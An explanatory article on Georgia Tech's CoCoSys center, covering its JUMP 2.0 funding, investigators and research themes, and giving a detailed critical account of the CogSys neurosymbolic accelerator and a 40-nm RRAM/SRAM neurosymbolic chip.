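# CoCoSys, the Center for the Co-Design of Cognitive Systems at Georgia Tech

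## How the center was founded, funded and staffed

The Center for the Co-Design of Cognitive Systems, or CoCoSys, is based at Georgia Tech in Atlanta and has partner teams at other American universities. Its researchers design AI programs together with the chips that run them. The center started in January 2023 under Arijit Raychowdhury, who chairs Georgia Tech's School of Electrical and Computer Engineering. It is one of seven centers in the Joint University Microelectronics Program 2.0, or JUMP 2.0, which pays for long-range university research on electronics.

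The Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC) and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) back JUMP 2.0. SRC is a non-profit consortium through which chip companies and government fund university research. When the program launched, SRC said its member companies get research results, basic intellectual property and experienced students in return. DARPA is the US Defense Department's agency for high-risk research. According to DARPA's *JUMP 2.0* page, more than a dozen chip and defense companies manage the research alongside SRC and DARPA.

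CoCoSys focuses on neurosymbolic AI. A neural network can learn from labeled pictures to tell a stop sign from a billboard, but its reasons are hard to extract. A symbolic program follows explicit rules, such as "at a stop sign, stop", that a person can read and check, but those rules don't help it find the sign in a photograph. A neurosymbolic system combines the two, typically using a network to perceive and rules, logic or probabilities to reason. *CogSys* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as AI that is more transparent, easier to interpret and more trustworthy. It adds that such systems learn from less data, which makes them promising for devices that work away from a data center.

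An accelerator is a chip, or part of one, that runs one class of computation faster or with less energy than a general processor can. Co-design means designing the algorithm, software and hardware together. Engineers can then build a chip for an algorithm that runs badly on every existing one, and the algorithm's inventors can adjust it to what that chip does efficiently.

### How SRC and DARPA chose the centers

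SRC's *Joint University Microelectronics Program 2.0 (JUMP 2.0) Research Announcement* (2021) opened the competition on December 22, 2021. Only US universities could apply, and each team had to pick one of seven themes. CoCoSys's theme was "cognition", meaning next-generation AI systems and architectures. SRC wanted exploratory work with a horizon of 8 to 12 years, leading to commercial and military uses between 2030 and 2035. A center that delivers a research prototype in its third or fourth year is therefore on schedule, even if no commercial product is based on it yet.

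Selection took two rounds. Teams had until March 7, 2022 to send white papers of at most six pages. SRC and DARPA reviewed these with the sponsoring companies, invited the most promising teams to write full proposals by June 22, and told them how to strengthen the plan and the team. A governing council was to pick the winners by August 23. Researchers with a good idea but no team could submit two pages on a single task. SRC would pass the names of promising applicants to the invited teams, but a task could be funded only as part of a winning center.

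SRC recommended that a center have no more than four research themes, with about five tasks in each. At the white-paper stage, a team could name at most half of its faculty, and no more than ten people, which left room for recruits. In the full proposal, at least a quarter of the faculty had to be new to SRC funding, and at least a quarter had to be early in their careers, either on the tenure track or within three years of getting tenure. Of the six criteria for judging proposals, scientific merit came first, the novelty and impact of the center second, the needs of the companies and DARPA third, and cost last.

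The winners could get awards of up to five years, with a checkpoint at two and a half years, or mid-2025 for a January 2023 start. SRC reserved the right to redirect the work at that point but promised not to reopen the competition.

CoCoSys's team, like others proposing a center for whole systems, had to define a quantitative "grand challenge" that the center would meet before the program ended. SRC's chief executive, Todd Younkin, listed four centers' challenges in *JUMP 2.0 Overview* (2023), which he presented at a DARPA summit. CUbiC, Columbia University's center for communications, aimed for wireless links that carry more than 10 terabits a second and use less than a picojoule per bit. ACE, a center for distributed computing at the University of Illinois, aimed for 100 times the performance and energy efficiency of the computers of 2030.

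CoCoSys's entry has four points and no number:

- secure, robust and seamless collaboration between people and AI
- a synthesis of neural, symbolic and probabilistic methods, for algorithms that are efficient, robust and explainable
- co-designed systems that lead from current accelerators to future "cognitive architectures"
- hardware that uses both standard chip technology and newer devices

Younkin gave no figure either for CogniSense, the smart-sensor center that Georgia Tech also leads. If CoCoSys's proposal contained a numerical target, SRC left it off the public slide. Because there is no public target from 2022, readers can compare the speedups and energy savings that CoCoSys researchers have reported since only with the baselines the researchers chose for each paper.

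### The budget

CoCoSys's funding can only be inferred, because Georgia Tech announced a single sum for its two centers. Georgia Tech (2023) put the total at about $65.7 million. UC Davis, which has a professor on the team of the other center, CogniSense, gives $28.2 million for that center, as does *Grant to develop sensors that mimic the brain’s ability to focus*, from the University of Illinois Chicago. That leaves about $37.5 million for CoCoSys, or $7.5 million a year over five years, which is above the $5 million to $7 million a year that SRC had spoken of for each center.

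Matching funds from the universities might explain the excess. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (UIUC, 2023) reported SRC's money separately from the universities' money for two other centers, ACE and PRISM (a center for memory and storage at UC San Diego). In both cases, SRC's part is within the range but the total is not.

| Center | From SRC | Announced total |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | $31.5 million | $39.6 million |
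| PRISM | $35.0 million | $50.4 million |
| CogniSense | no breakdown | $28.2 million |
| CoCoSys | no breakdown | about $37.5 million, by subtraction |

SRC supplied about 80 percent of ACE's total and 69 percent of PRISM's. If CoCoSys's universities contributed on the same scale, SRC's part would be between $26 million and $30 million, well within the range. But Georgia Tech called the whole sum a grant from SRC in its headline, with no mention of matching funds. The $28.2 million for CogniSense may also be SRC money alone, while the $65.7 million includes the universities' part. Subtracting one from the other would then count CogniSense's matching funds as part of CoCoSys's budget. The announcements probably don't support an estimate of the center's whole budget more precise than $30 million to $40 million.

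That would make it a typical center for this series of programs. Younkin put the total for JUMP 2.0 at $245 million, exactly what seven centers would receive at the ceiling of $7 million a year for five years. The two previous programs, STARnet from 2013 and the first JUMP from 2018, had six centers each and totaled $202 million and $208 million. The average per center therefore rose from just under $34 million to $35 million in ten years, not adjusted for inflation.

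The center's funding is modest when divided among its many laboratories. Arizona State University's share is $2,125,001 for the five years from January 2023 to December 2027, according to the grant record in Arizona Board of Regents' *COCOSYS*. Yu Cao is the principal investigator and Jae-sun Seo is the co-investigator. The grant averages about $425,000 a year for the two professors and any students and postdocs they support.

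### Investigators and sponsors

Raychowdhury's deputy is Anand Raghunathan, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Purdue University. His title was associate director in 2023, and by 2026 Georgia Tech was calling him co-director. Purdue University's *Purdue Engineering to play key role in two new SRC JUMP 2.0 centers* names three more Purdue investigators: Kaushik Roy, Vijay Raghunathan and Sumeet Gupta. Under the first JUMP, Purdue had led C-BRIC, a $35 million center on brain-inspired computing. C-BRIC aimed to develop cognitive computing for autonomous machines, so CoCoSys continued a line of research that SRC and DARPA had funded since 2018.

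The founding team at Georgia Tech included Larry Heck, Azad Naeemi and Tushar Krishna, according to the university's launch announcement, which Semiconductor Digest reprinted. Naresh Shanbhag of Illinois leads one of the research themes. Cao and Seo, who were first listed on the center's grant at Arizona State, bring the total to eleven named investigators at four universities.

The full membership is larger, but the launch announcements do not list it. In 2023 Younkin counted 141 faculty members at 42 universities across all seven centers, or about 20 faculty members per center. The students who won poster prizes at CoCoSys's review in March 2026 came from Kennesaw State University, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Cornell Tech and the University of Southern California. A poster prize at the center's own review is good evidence that the student's laboratory takes part, though it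 does not show on what terms. Authorship is weaker evidence, since researchers often write papers with people outside their grants.

The sponsors include IBM, Intel, Raytheon, TSMC and Samsung, which Georgia Tech's launch announcement lists among the industrial participants in JUMP 2.0. In its account of the 2026 review, Georgia Tech mentions IBM, Intel, TSMC and RTX (Raytheon's parent company) as firms that worked with CoCoSys's students. The full consortium, SRC, is larger. The engineering school at the University of California, Los Angeles, UCLA Samueli, describes it as a group of 19 semiconductor companies.

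The companies pay mostly for early access. Under the 2021 announcement, each center must hold an annual review, meet with "liaisons" (company engineers who follow particular tasks), run online workshops, hand over publications and theses, and file patents in promising areas. It must also help sponsors meet and hire students. Younkin counted 251 liaisons across the program in its first year, more than one for every faculty member. DARPA similarly assigned each center one of its program managers as a mentor, in CoCoSys's case John Davies, whose fields are electronic warfare and advanced processing. The mentors attend the yearly reviews and look for ideas that could grow into new DARPA programs.

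Akshat Ramachandran, a Georgia Tech doctoral student who works on making AI models smaller, told the university that industry is where new problems turn up, and that contact with industry had steered his research. Such contact is an advantage for an engineering center, but it also means that the people best placed to comment on CoCoSys's progress, the liaisons and the sponsors, have a stake in it.

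### From a "digital human" to four themes

In January 2023 Raychowdhury described the center's mission as the question of how to build "a perfect digital human". He wanted AI that could listen to two people talking, learn from the conversation and join in. It should also pick up visual cues, explain itself, and work in real time on little energy. He said machines already beat people at some narrow tasks but were poor at working with people and did not keep learning from them. The uses he had in mind included healthcare, disaster relief, training and games.

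Georgia Tech's 2023 launch announcement promoted the digital human as the center's application and did not mention neurosymbolic AI. Its account of the 2026 review leaves out the digital human and says the center's leaders made a "big bet" on neurosymbolic AI when they wrote the proposal. Other documents from 2023 support the claim that neurosymbolic AI was part of the plan from the start. Purdue's announcement gives digital humans and collaborative robots as the goal and "neuro-symbolic-probabilistic" algorithms as part of the means, and Younkin's slide has the same combination.

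Full proposals were due in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public. CoCoSys's leaders therefore committed to adding symbols and rules to neural networks before most people had seen what a large neural network could do on its own.

Purdue's announcement divides the research into four areas. The first is algorithms that combine neural, symbolic and probabilistic methods. The second is "technology-driven hardware motifs", which appears to mean circuit building blocks that exploit particular kinds of device or memory. The third is the co-design of algorithms and hardware, and the fourth is "collective and collaborative intelligence", or how AI systems work with one another and with people.

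These are very likely the center's four formal themes. SRC recommended at most four, and Georgia Tech reports that CoCoSys gave its 2026 poster awards in four themes, but doesn't name the themes. Only one has direct confirmation. UIUC says Shanbhag leads CoCoSys's research in "Neural, Symbolic, and Probabilistic Algorithms", which matches the first of Purdue's areas almost word for word.

Some of the work CoCoSys funds doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. *3D-Carbon* (2023) presents a tool for modeling the carbon footprint of chips with stacked or side-by-side parts, and acknowledges partial funding from CoCoSys. The tool is useful to anyone who plans advanced hardware, but it has no particular tie to symbols, rules or digital humans. A paper that acknowledges CoCoSys may therefore have little to do with the center's neurosymbolic approach.

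### Students and the end date

Raychowdhury says the center had trained more than 150 students by March 2026, and he expects them to have a huge impact on society and industry over the coming decades. Georgia Tech describes their training as equal in importance to the neurosymbolic chip that the center finished designing in 2025. The number is plausible, since Shanbhag expected at the outset that each center would have about a hundred graduate students. Georgia Tech does not break the figure down by degree or say where the students went, but it names two postdoctoral researchers who became professors. Yan Fang, who joined CoCoSys at Georgia Tech when it began, is now an assistant professor at Kennesaw State. Mohamed Ibrahim is an assistant professor at the University of Texas at Dallas, where his laboratory studies AI systems that interact with people. He traces his interest in co-design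 to meeting researchers from other fields at the center. Raghunathan says some former students went into industry and came back as sponsors.

The center's end date is less clear than its start. SRC's announcement allowed awards of up to five years from January 1, 2023, or until the end of 2027. Arizona State's grant ends on December 31, 2027, and Younkin drew the program's timeline from 2023 to 2028. CoCoSys seemed to be on that schedule in 2025. A note beneath Georgia Tech's *CogniSense Holds Third Annual Review* (2025) says that CoCoSys celebrated its halfway point at its third review. Its second was in March 2024, according to Georgia Tech's *CogniSense Holds Second Annual Review* (2024), so the timing roughly fits a five-year term.

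After the center's review on March 25, 2026, Georgia Tech called it the "final" one and wrote of the "final months" left in the timeline. On a five-year schedule, 21 months remained, enough for another review in spring 2027. CogniSense, which started on the same day under the same rules, had reported in December 2025 that it was entering its last two years.

Georgia Tech gives no reason for the difference. Its account does not mention the mid-2025 checkpoint, a change in funding or a successor program, and its statement that the review "may be one of the last times" the group meets in person leaves a little room for doubt. STARnet and the first JUMP each had a successor after five years, but that is no evidence that JUMP 2.0 will have one or that it would include neurosymbolic AI. For the time remaining, the center's leaders had one large job in mind, using the first round of tests to make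 a second generation of the chip.

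## CogSys: why neurosymbolic programs run slowly, and a design to speed them up

CogSys, an accelerator with its own algorithm and scheduling software, is the center's clearest example of co-design. Wan and colleagues presented it in 2025, after taking measurements to learn why existing processors run neurosymbolic programs slowly. They produced a detailed layout and a simulator but did not fabricate the accelerator. *Efficient Processing of Neuro-Symbolic AI*, by Wan, Liu and colleagues, lists a best-paper award for CogSys from JUMP 2.0.

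The main test program is NVSA (neuro-vector-symbolic architecture), which researchers at IBM and ETH Zurich built to solve Raven's progressive matrices, a long-established test of abstract reasoning that uses picture puzzles. Each puzzle shows a three-by-three grid of panels with the last one missing. The solver has to work out the rules that govern the rows and pick the missing panel from eight candidates. For example, the third panel in each row might have as many shapes as the first two combined.

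In *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues, 2022), a neural network estimates probabilities for the number, position, type, size and color of the shapes in each panel. Vector arithmetic then tests the possible rules on the first two rows, applies the most probable ones to the third row to predict the missing panel, and chooses the candidate answer closest to that prediction.

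### Symbols as vectors

A vector-symbolic architecture represents each symbol, such as "red" or "square", as a long list of numbers, called a vector. The part of NVSA that reads the panels uses random vectors of 512 entries, each +1 or −1. Two random vectors of that length are almost certain to be nearly unrelated, so the program can tell symbols apart by measuring how similar their vectors are.

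To describe an object, the program "binds" its attributes by multiplying their vectors entry by entry. For example, with four entries instead of 512, let "red" be (1, −1, −1, 1) and "square" be (1, 1, −1, −1). Their product, (1, −1, 1, −1), stands for a red square. Multiplying it by "red" again gives back "square", so the program can take a combined symbol apart. For a scene with several objects, the program adds the object vectors.

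The reasoning part binds vectors by circular convolution. For two vectors A and B of length N, with positions counted from zero, the result C is

C[n] = Σ A[k]·B[(n−k) mod N]

where the sum runs over every k from 0 to N−1. "Mod N" means that an index that runs off one end of the vector comes back at the other. With A = (1,2,3) and B = (1,1,0):

- C[0] = 1·1 + 2·0 + 3·1 = 4
- C[1] = 1·1 + 2·1 + 3·0 = 3
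- C[2] = 1·0 + 2·1 + 3·1 = 5

So C = (4,3,5). Circular convolution is useful for the puzzles because it can add numbers. Suppose a vector with a single 1 in position 2 stands for "two shapes", and one with a single 1 in position 3 stands for "three shapes". If the vectors are long enough, their circular convolution has a single 1 in position 5. When the network spreads its probability over several positions, the same operation gives the probability of each possible sum. NVSA can therefore test the addition rule by convolving the vectors for the first two panels of a row and comparing the result with the third. Its actual vectors have 1,024 entries in four blocks, and it convolves each block separately.

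Hersche and colleagues introduced this arithmetic to save time. An older method searched through every way a rule could apply. On 2,000 puzzles of the most crowded type, an unrestricted search took 10.7 days, while NVSA's reasoning part took 63 minutes.

### Where the time goes

Even so, the vector arithmetic is the slow part of NVSA on ordinary hardware. Before CogSys, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2024) profiled seven neurosymbolic programs in *Towards Efficient Neuro-Symbolic AI*. The CogSys team examined four programs: NVSA, its search-based predecessor PrAE, a relative called LVRF that learns the rules, and MIMONet, which processes several inputs at once. The team ran them on a desktop graphics processor (GPU), two small Nvidia boards for robots and other devices, and a 4-watt version of Google's TPU, a chip for neural networks.

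Wan and colleagues found that the symbolic steps take 87 percent of NVSA's running time but do only 19 percent of its arithmetic. An average symbolic operation therefore takes almost 30 times as long as a neural one. Even if the neural network took no time, NVSA would run only about 1.15 times faster (100 divided by 87), so a chip that speeds up only neural networks can't help much. Making the symbolic steps instantaneous would make NVSA about 7.7 times faster, and any further gain would require speeding up the neural network too.

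The symbolic routines run slowly because the GPU's arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for data from memory. In two typical symbolic routines, the units were less than 6 percent busy, while the routines used 78 and 91 percent of the memory bandwidth. During matrix multiplication, the main neural operation, the units were 90 percent busy and the program used 15 percent of the bandwidth.

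Moving data for the symbolic steps took about half the total time, and more than 80 percent of that was spent copying from the main processor to the GPU. Better software might avoid some of this copying without a new chip. Enlarging the puzzle grid from two-by-two to three-by-three multiplied the running time by five.

The symbolic part takes most of the running time in only some neurosymbolic programs. In the 2024 study, its share ranged from 27 percent to 92 percent and was highest for NVSA. Susskind, Arden and colleagues (2021), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, profiled three other programs and found that the neural part took most of the time wherever they could clearly separate the two. NVSA is therefore close to the best case for a chip like CogSys.

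### Factorization in place of a large codebook

To read a panel, NVSA compares the network's output with a codebook, which holds one vector for every possible kind of object. Its puzzles have 5 shapes, 6 sizes, 10 colors and 22 positions, so the codebook needs 5 × 6 × 10 × 22 = 6,600 vectors. Wan and colleagues report that such codebooks take up tens to hundreds of megabytes, too large for the on-chip memory of a small accelerator.

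Factorization stores only the vectors for the separate attribute values. Three attributes with ten values each need 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combined vectors but only 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 separate ones. For NVSA's attributes, 43 vectors could replace the 6,600. In exchange, the program has to work out which separate vectors went into a combined one. It starts with a guess for each attribute and improves the guesses in rounds. For color, a round goes as follows:

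1. The program unbinds its current guesses for all the other attributes from the combined vector. If those guesses are good, the result is close to the right color vector.
2. It compares this result with each color vector on its list and gives each one a similarity score.
3. It adds up the color vectors, weighted by their scores, and uses the sum as its next guess.

The program does the same for the other attributes and repeats the process until the guesses stop changing. Because a guess can be a blend of many values, each round tests many combinations at once. Sometimes the search keeps cycling through the same wrong guesses. Wan and colleagues add random noise in the second and third steps, which breaks these loops and reduces the number of rounds.

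The basic idea came from earlier work by Hersche and colleagues, who had suggested replacing NVSA's codebook this way. Several of them published a factorizer in 2023. CogSys's version is barely more accurate, averaging 95.4 percent against 95.3 percent across seven puzzle layouts. The Georgia Tech team had also designed hardware for the task before. *H3DFact* (2024) presents a 3D stack of memory arrays that compute in place and use the natural randomness of their devices to supply the noise.

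Factorization saves less memory for NVSA than the codebook example suggests, reducing the program from 38 to 32 megabytes. Switching to 8-bit numbers then reduces it to 8 megabytes, so most of the saving comes from the lower precision. Accuracy on RAVEN, a standard set of these puzzles, hardly changes. It is 98.5 percent without either change, 98.7 percent with factorization, and 98.6 percent with both.

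### Processing elements that do both kinds of work

The core of a TPU is a systolic array, a grid of small multiply-and-add units that pass numbers to their neighbors each clock cycle. It suits matrix multiplication because it uses each number in many multiplications. To do circular convolution on such an array, a program has to write out all the rotated copies of B as one matrix. For vectors of 1,024 entries, that matrix has more than a million numbers, and the array uses each of them only once. By the paper's formulas, the array does about two arithmetic operations for every number fetched.

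CogSys avoids the matrix with a method that its designers call bubble streaming. Each unit in a column holds one entry of A, and the entries of B flow down past them. An extra register in each unit, the "bubble", delays B by one tick. The running totals move down the same column without that delay, so each total meets a different entry of B at every unit and leaves the bottom as a finished entry of C. This timing has the same effect as rotation, so the chip never needs the rotated copies. For vectors of 1,024 entries, operations per fetched number rise from two to about 680.

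Each column can also work on its own convolution. In an example from Wan (2025), *Demystifying Neuro-Symbolic AI for Software-Hardware Co-Design*, a three-by-three grid finishes three convolutions in 8 ticks, while a TPU-like array needs 24.

The same units run the neural network. A switch in each unit sets whether its second input comes from the neighbor on the left, as in matrix multiplication, or from the delay register. Wan and colleagues considered using separate units for the two kinds of work, but half of the units would usually be idle. They estimate such a chip would take twice as long as CogSys at about the same size.

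The full array has 16,384 units in 16 blocks, which can work together or separately. NVSA has 210 convolutions, which take 210 rounds if the whole array works on one at a time. Splitting the array into 32 groups that each take their own convolution reduces this to 14 rounds, although each round then reads 24 times as much from memory. The software picks an arrangement for each program.

### The scheduler

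NVSA cannot start reasoning about a puzzle until the network has processed the panels, which leaves part of an ordinary accelerator idle. CogSys's scheduler fills the idle time with work from other puzzles. While some blocks run the network on the current batch, others do the vector arithmetic for the previous batch.

The main processor plans all this before the program starts, since the size and order of every step are known in advance. It takes the steps whose inputs are ready and assigns them to free blocks, giving neural steps larger groups of blocks than symbolic steps. A robot that handles one problem at a time would probably gain less, because it has no earlier batch to fill the gaps.

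### What each remedy contributes

To measure how much each hardware technique contributes, Wan and colleagues simulated CogSys with some of them removed. The scheduler alone reduces the running time by 28 percent. Adding the flexible array brings the reduction to 61 percent, and adding the switchable units brings it to 71 percent. These three steps are speedups of about 1.4, 1.8 and 1.3 times, for a total of about 3.4.

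The new algorithm has a smaller effect on speed. On the Xavier NX, one of the two small Nvidia boards, it takes 89.5 percent of the time that the original NVSA takes on the RAVEN puzzles. On the simulated CogSys chip, it takes 1.76 percent of the original time, about 51 times faster than on the Xavier NX. The three hardware techniques account for a factor of only 3.4, so the remaining factor of about 15 has to come from the rest of the chip, such as its size and fast memory.

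Wan and colleagues conclude that co-design is necessary, but they don't test the original NVSA on the CogSys chip, which would show whether it is. If the original also ran about 50 times faster there than on the Xavier NX, the hardware would account for nearly all of the speedup. The results do show that the new algorithm helps little on an old chip.

### Speed, area and power

The GPU timings come from real devices. The speed figures for CogSys come from a simulator that counts clock cycles, and its area and power figures come from standard chip-design software set up for TSMC's 28-nanometer process.

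The best-known result is that CogSys is 75.9 times faster than a TPU-like array and needs only 4.8 percent more area. The array is the team's own model of a TPU, with the same number of units as CogSys. That speedup is the peak for circular convolution alone, with a thousand or more convolutions to do. In Wan's slides, the gain for a single convolution ranges from zero to about 9.5 times, and CogSys runs whole programs at 2 to 16 times the speed of three AI accelerator designs, including the TPU-like one.

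CogSys is roughly 4 to 96 times faster than GPUs across five sets of reasoning problems. The largest speedup is over a small board that was eight years old when the paper appeared. The first three speedups below are for RAVEN.

| Nvidia processor | Released | CogSys is faster by |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson TX2 (small board) | 2017 | 90.8 times |
| Xavier NX (small board) | 2020 | 56.8 times |
| RTX 2080 Ti (desktop) | 2018 | 4.6 times |
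| V100 (data center) | 2017 | 4.43 times |
| A100 (data center) | 2020 | 1.43 times |

A data-center GPU newer than the A100 would probably be faster than CogSys. The comparison is still impressive for a tiny chip made with an older process, and the main argument for CogSys is its energy efficiency. *REASON* (2026), a later paper from the team, profiles six programs on newer hardware, an A6000 GPU and a Jetson Orin board.

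Wan and colleagues report that CogSys solves a task in 0.3 seconds, uses 1.48 watts and occupies 4 mm². They say it is 730 times as energy-efficient as the RTX 2080 Ti and 241 times as energy-efficient as the A100. The A100 figure equals the speedup of 1.43 multiplied by 250 watts and divided by 1.48 watts, so they seem to have assumed that the GPU draws its full rated power, although a GPU that is mostly waiting for memory usually draws less.

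The 1.48 watts also cover only the accelerator, not the main processor or external memory. The design assumes memory that delivers 700 gigabytes a second, more than the RTX 2080 Ti has and over ten times what the two small boards have. At full speed, such memory would draw several times 1.48 watts. A complete device would still use much less power than a desktop GPU, but the advantage would be well below 730 times.

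The area figures are also easy to misread. The 4.8 percent overhead is for a version that uses 8-bit floating-point numbers, whose array takes up 9.9 mm². The 4 mm² chip uses 8-bit integers, for which the overhead is 12.1 percent. In the paper's breakdown, that chip's array and extra vector unit alone add up to 4 mm², so the figure apparently leaves out the 4.5 megabytes of on-chip memory. Wan's slides from April 2025 give an area of 4.9 mm² and a clock speed of 600 megahertz, while the paper gives 4 mm² and 800 megahertz.

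### The "over 3 minutes" on a GPU

The CogSys paper also reports that NVSA takes over 3 minutes for a single task, even on a TPU or a desktop GPU. This is inconsistent with the other results. If CogSys takes 0.3 seconds and is 4.6 times faster than the RTX 2080 Ti, the GPU takes about 1.4 seconds. A GPU that took 3 minutes would be 600 times slower than CogSys.

Wan and colleagues cite a paper by Hersche and colleagues for the 3 minutes, but the times for NVSA in that paper are much shorter. NVSA's reasoning part took between 12.6 and 63.2 minutes of processor time for 2,000 puzzles on ordinary CPUs, or 0.4 to 1.9 seconds per puzzle.

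The 2024 profiling study has a closer match. Wan and colleagues report 380 seconds for NVSA's "task" on the RTX 2080 Ti and 7,507 seconds on the Jetson TX2, which makes the Jetson about 20 times slower. The CogSys speedups imply the same ratio, so both papers probably timed the same work but counted it differently. A "task" would then mean a few hundred puzzles in the 2024 study and one puzzle in the 0.3-second result.

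Hersche and colleagues had already described NVSA as running in real time on CPUs, which weakens the claim that CogSys is the first to make such reasoning run in real time. CogSys's contribution is comparable or better speed from an accelerator small enough for a portable device.

Building CogSys would still require a chip factory. *NSFlow* (2025) describes a cheaper alternative, software that analyzes a neurosymbolic program and generates a matching design for an FPGA. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure after buying it.

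## The 40-nanometer neurosymbolic chip

CogSys exists only as a layout and a simulation, but several of its designers also worked on a neurosymbolic chip that has been manufactured. *A 40-nm Programmable Heterogeneous SoC With 5.625/0.85 MB RRAM/SRAM* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes the chip and reports measurements of it. Seven of the paper's eleven authors work at Georgia Tech and four at TSMC, the sponsor that manufactured the chip.

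This is almost certainly the chip that Georgia Tech says was taped out, meaning its final design was sent to the factory, just before the center's 2025 annual review. The paper acknowledges funding from CoCoSys, and the project page by Wan and colleagues lists no other tape-out. The dates also fit, since Wan won a poster prize at the center in March 2025 for work that included a system on a chip (SoC), and Liu and colleagues submitted their paper that July.

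Wan and colleagues had already given the chip's peak efficiency, 10.8 trillion operations per second per watt (TOPS/W), in a paper for a conference in late May 2025. The 2026 paper presents the same number as a measurement, but it may have started as an estimate, since a factory usually needs a few months to make a chip.

### Two kinds of memory

The chip has ten neural tiles, two symbolic tiles and a small processor, called a microcontroller, that sends the tiles instructions. Each neural tile holds 576 kilobytes of resistive RAM (RRAM), for a total of 5.625 megabytes. The chip also has 0.85 megabytes of static RAM (SRAM), including the symbolic tiles' memory and the buffers tiles use to exchange data.

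An RRAM cell stores a bit in the resistance of a tiny filament, which a voltage pulse can form or break. It keeps the bit without power. Liu and colleagues calculate from the layout that RRAM cells are 2.9 times as dense as SRAM cells, or 2.2 times as dense when the circuits that read and write them are included. At their density of 4.8 megabits per square millimeter, the chip's RRAM takes up about 9.4 mm². The same amount of SRAM would take up about 21 mm².

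A neural network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, take up a lot of space and stay fixed while the network runs, so they suit RRAM. The symbolic steps pass their data through a chain of different operations, and a delay in one holds up the next. The chip uses SRAM for these steps because its data path typically has less than half the delay of RRAM's. An RRAM read takes several clock cycles, and the chip then has to correct errors and rearrange the data.

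The 5.625 megabytes seem to be the capacity with error correction off. Liu and colleagues say that bypassing error correction gives 12.5 percent more storage, so the capacity with it on would be 5 megabytes. They recommend the bypass for programs that tolerate noise, such as NVSA, the puzzle solver that CogSys was built around.

The symbolic tiles have circuits for two kinds of program. Logic programs need whole-number arithmetic, for example to weigh the parts of an "and" or an "or". Vector-symbolic programs can mostly work on single bits. If 0 stands for +1 and 1 for −1, multiplying two vectors becomes XOR, an operation that gives 1 wherever two bits differ. In the earlier example, "red" becomes 0110, "square" becomes 0011, and a red square becomes 0101.

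The tiles also contain CogSys's switchable unit for matrices and convolutions, so that part of the earlier design now exists in silicon.

### Reading a bit

To read an RRAM cell, the chip puts a small voltage across it and compares the resulting current with a reference. The voltage has to stay below about 300 millivolts, because a higher one could gradually change the stored data. The current is therefore weak and takes time to build up. The other steps, resetting the circuit and making the comparison, take less than 200 trillionths of a second.

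Some earlier designs gave each step a fixed share of the reading time, which was more than the fast steps needed. Others timed the steps with chains of delay gates, which don't adjust when the clock speed changes. Liu and colleagues tie the timing to the chip's clock and leave more than 75 percent of the reading time for the current. A second mode, for aged cells whose resistance has drifted, leaves more than 85 percent.

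In measurements, the whole chip worked at supply voltages down to 0.73 volts, though the paper's introduction gives 0.7. The team's previous chip in the same process needed 0.8 volts. Reading a bit at the lowest voltage takes 0.247 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), only 3.5 percent less than the earlier chip's 0.256. The lower voltage probably matters more because the energy used by digital logic falls roughly with the square of the voltage, so going from 0.8 to 0.73 volts should save about 17 percent.

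The 5.625 megabytes of RRAM hold 47.2 million bits, so reading all of them once takes

47.2 million × 0.247 picojoules ≈ 11.7 microjoules.

A program that did this 100 times a second would use about 1.2 milliwatts for reading, not counting arithmetic or moving data between tiles.

To fill the memory, the controller has to write each cell, check it and often write it again. Filling all of it takes about 70 seconds at 43 milliwatts, or 3 joules, which is roughly 260,000 times the energy of reading it. The chip therefore suits a network that users load once and run many times.

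In tests, the team read the data stored in a full 576-kilobyte tile with no errors after calibrating the reference, even without error correction. Without calibration, error correction reduced the error rate about a thousandfold.

### Turning off idle parts

A neurosymbolic program rarely uses every tile at once. Liu and colleagues wrote a scheduler that works out in advance which parts the chip can turn off. The scheduler runs on a separate computer, where it executes the program once, records which functions depend on which, and traces the operations inside each function. It then divides the work into rounds long enough that turning a part off saves more energy than switching it off and back on uses.

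The choice for each round depends on the work in it:

- If there is a special symbolic operation, such as circular convolution, the symbolic tiles stay on. The neural tiles run at full or reduced capacity, depending on how much neural work there is.
- If there is only neural work, and plenty of it, the symbolic tiles can go off.
- If there is only a little neural work, the symbolic tiles do it themselves and the RRAM serves purely as storage.

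The microcontroller carries out these choices while the program runs. With the RRAM off and the logic's clock stopped, the team measured 0.34 milliwatts. With the system powered down and only the SRAM keeping its contents, the chip leaked 70 microwatts.

A plan made from one recorded run works well for programs like NVSA, which repeat the same steps for every puzzle. Some symbolic programs, such as a search that stops when it finds an answer, take a different path for each input. For those, the scheduler would probably have to leave more of the chip on.

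### Results on eight programs

Liu and colleagues tested the chip on eight programs. Four are the vector-based ones the CogSys team had studied: NVSA, PrAE, LVRF and MIMONet. Three combine networks with formal logic, for tasks such as proving theorems and answering queries. The last predicts what the user of an assistive robot intends to do.

The scheduler reduced power by a factor of 6.47, evidently compared with the same chip without this power management, so the figure doesn't show how the chip compares with a GPU. The figure is the average across programs in the paper's measurement section but the maximum in its introduction. The energy used for a task falls by the same factor only if the task takes no longer, and moving neural work to the two symbolic tiles could slow it down.

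The 10.8 TOPS/W figure is the peak across the eight programs. The team measured the neural tiles' efficiency while they multiplied matrices in every clock cycle with all their computing logic active. Most real programs would keep them less busy. At 10.8 TOPS/W, an operation uses 0.093 picojoules, but reading an 8-bit weight uses almost 2 picojoules. To reach the peak with 8-bit weights, the chip would have to use each weight in more than 20 operations per read, for instance by processing several inputs together. A device that handles one input at a time would be less efficient.

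Longer vectors improve accuracy only up to a point, which differs between programs, so the chip accepts vectors of 128 to 4,096 bits. Shorter vectors save power, since the symbolic processor's consumption grows roughly in line with vector length. At 2,048 bits, the processor accounts for less than 28 percent of total power.

Liu and colleagues also report that their random-vector generator improved accuracy on reasoning tasks by 24.3 percent over a common alternative, the linear-feedback shift register. Such a large gain may mean that the alternative was weak. They estimated from the layout that the generator also uses 53 percent less memory and has 38 percent less delay.

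### Comparison with other chips

The paper compares the chip with other research chips that store data in RRAM or in MRAM, a magnetic memory that also keeps its contents without power. CHIMERA (2021) is an RRAM chip for training and running neural networks. A Georgia Tech chip (2023) tracks moving targets and does part of its arithmetic inside the RRAM. The chips by Zhang and colleagues (2022) and Hsu and colleagues (2025) use a newer manufacturing process.

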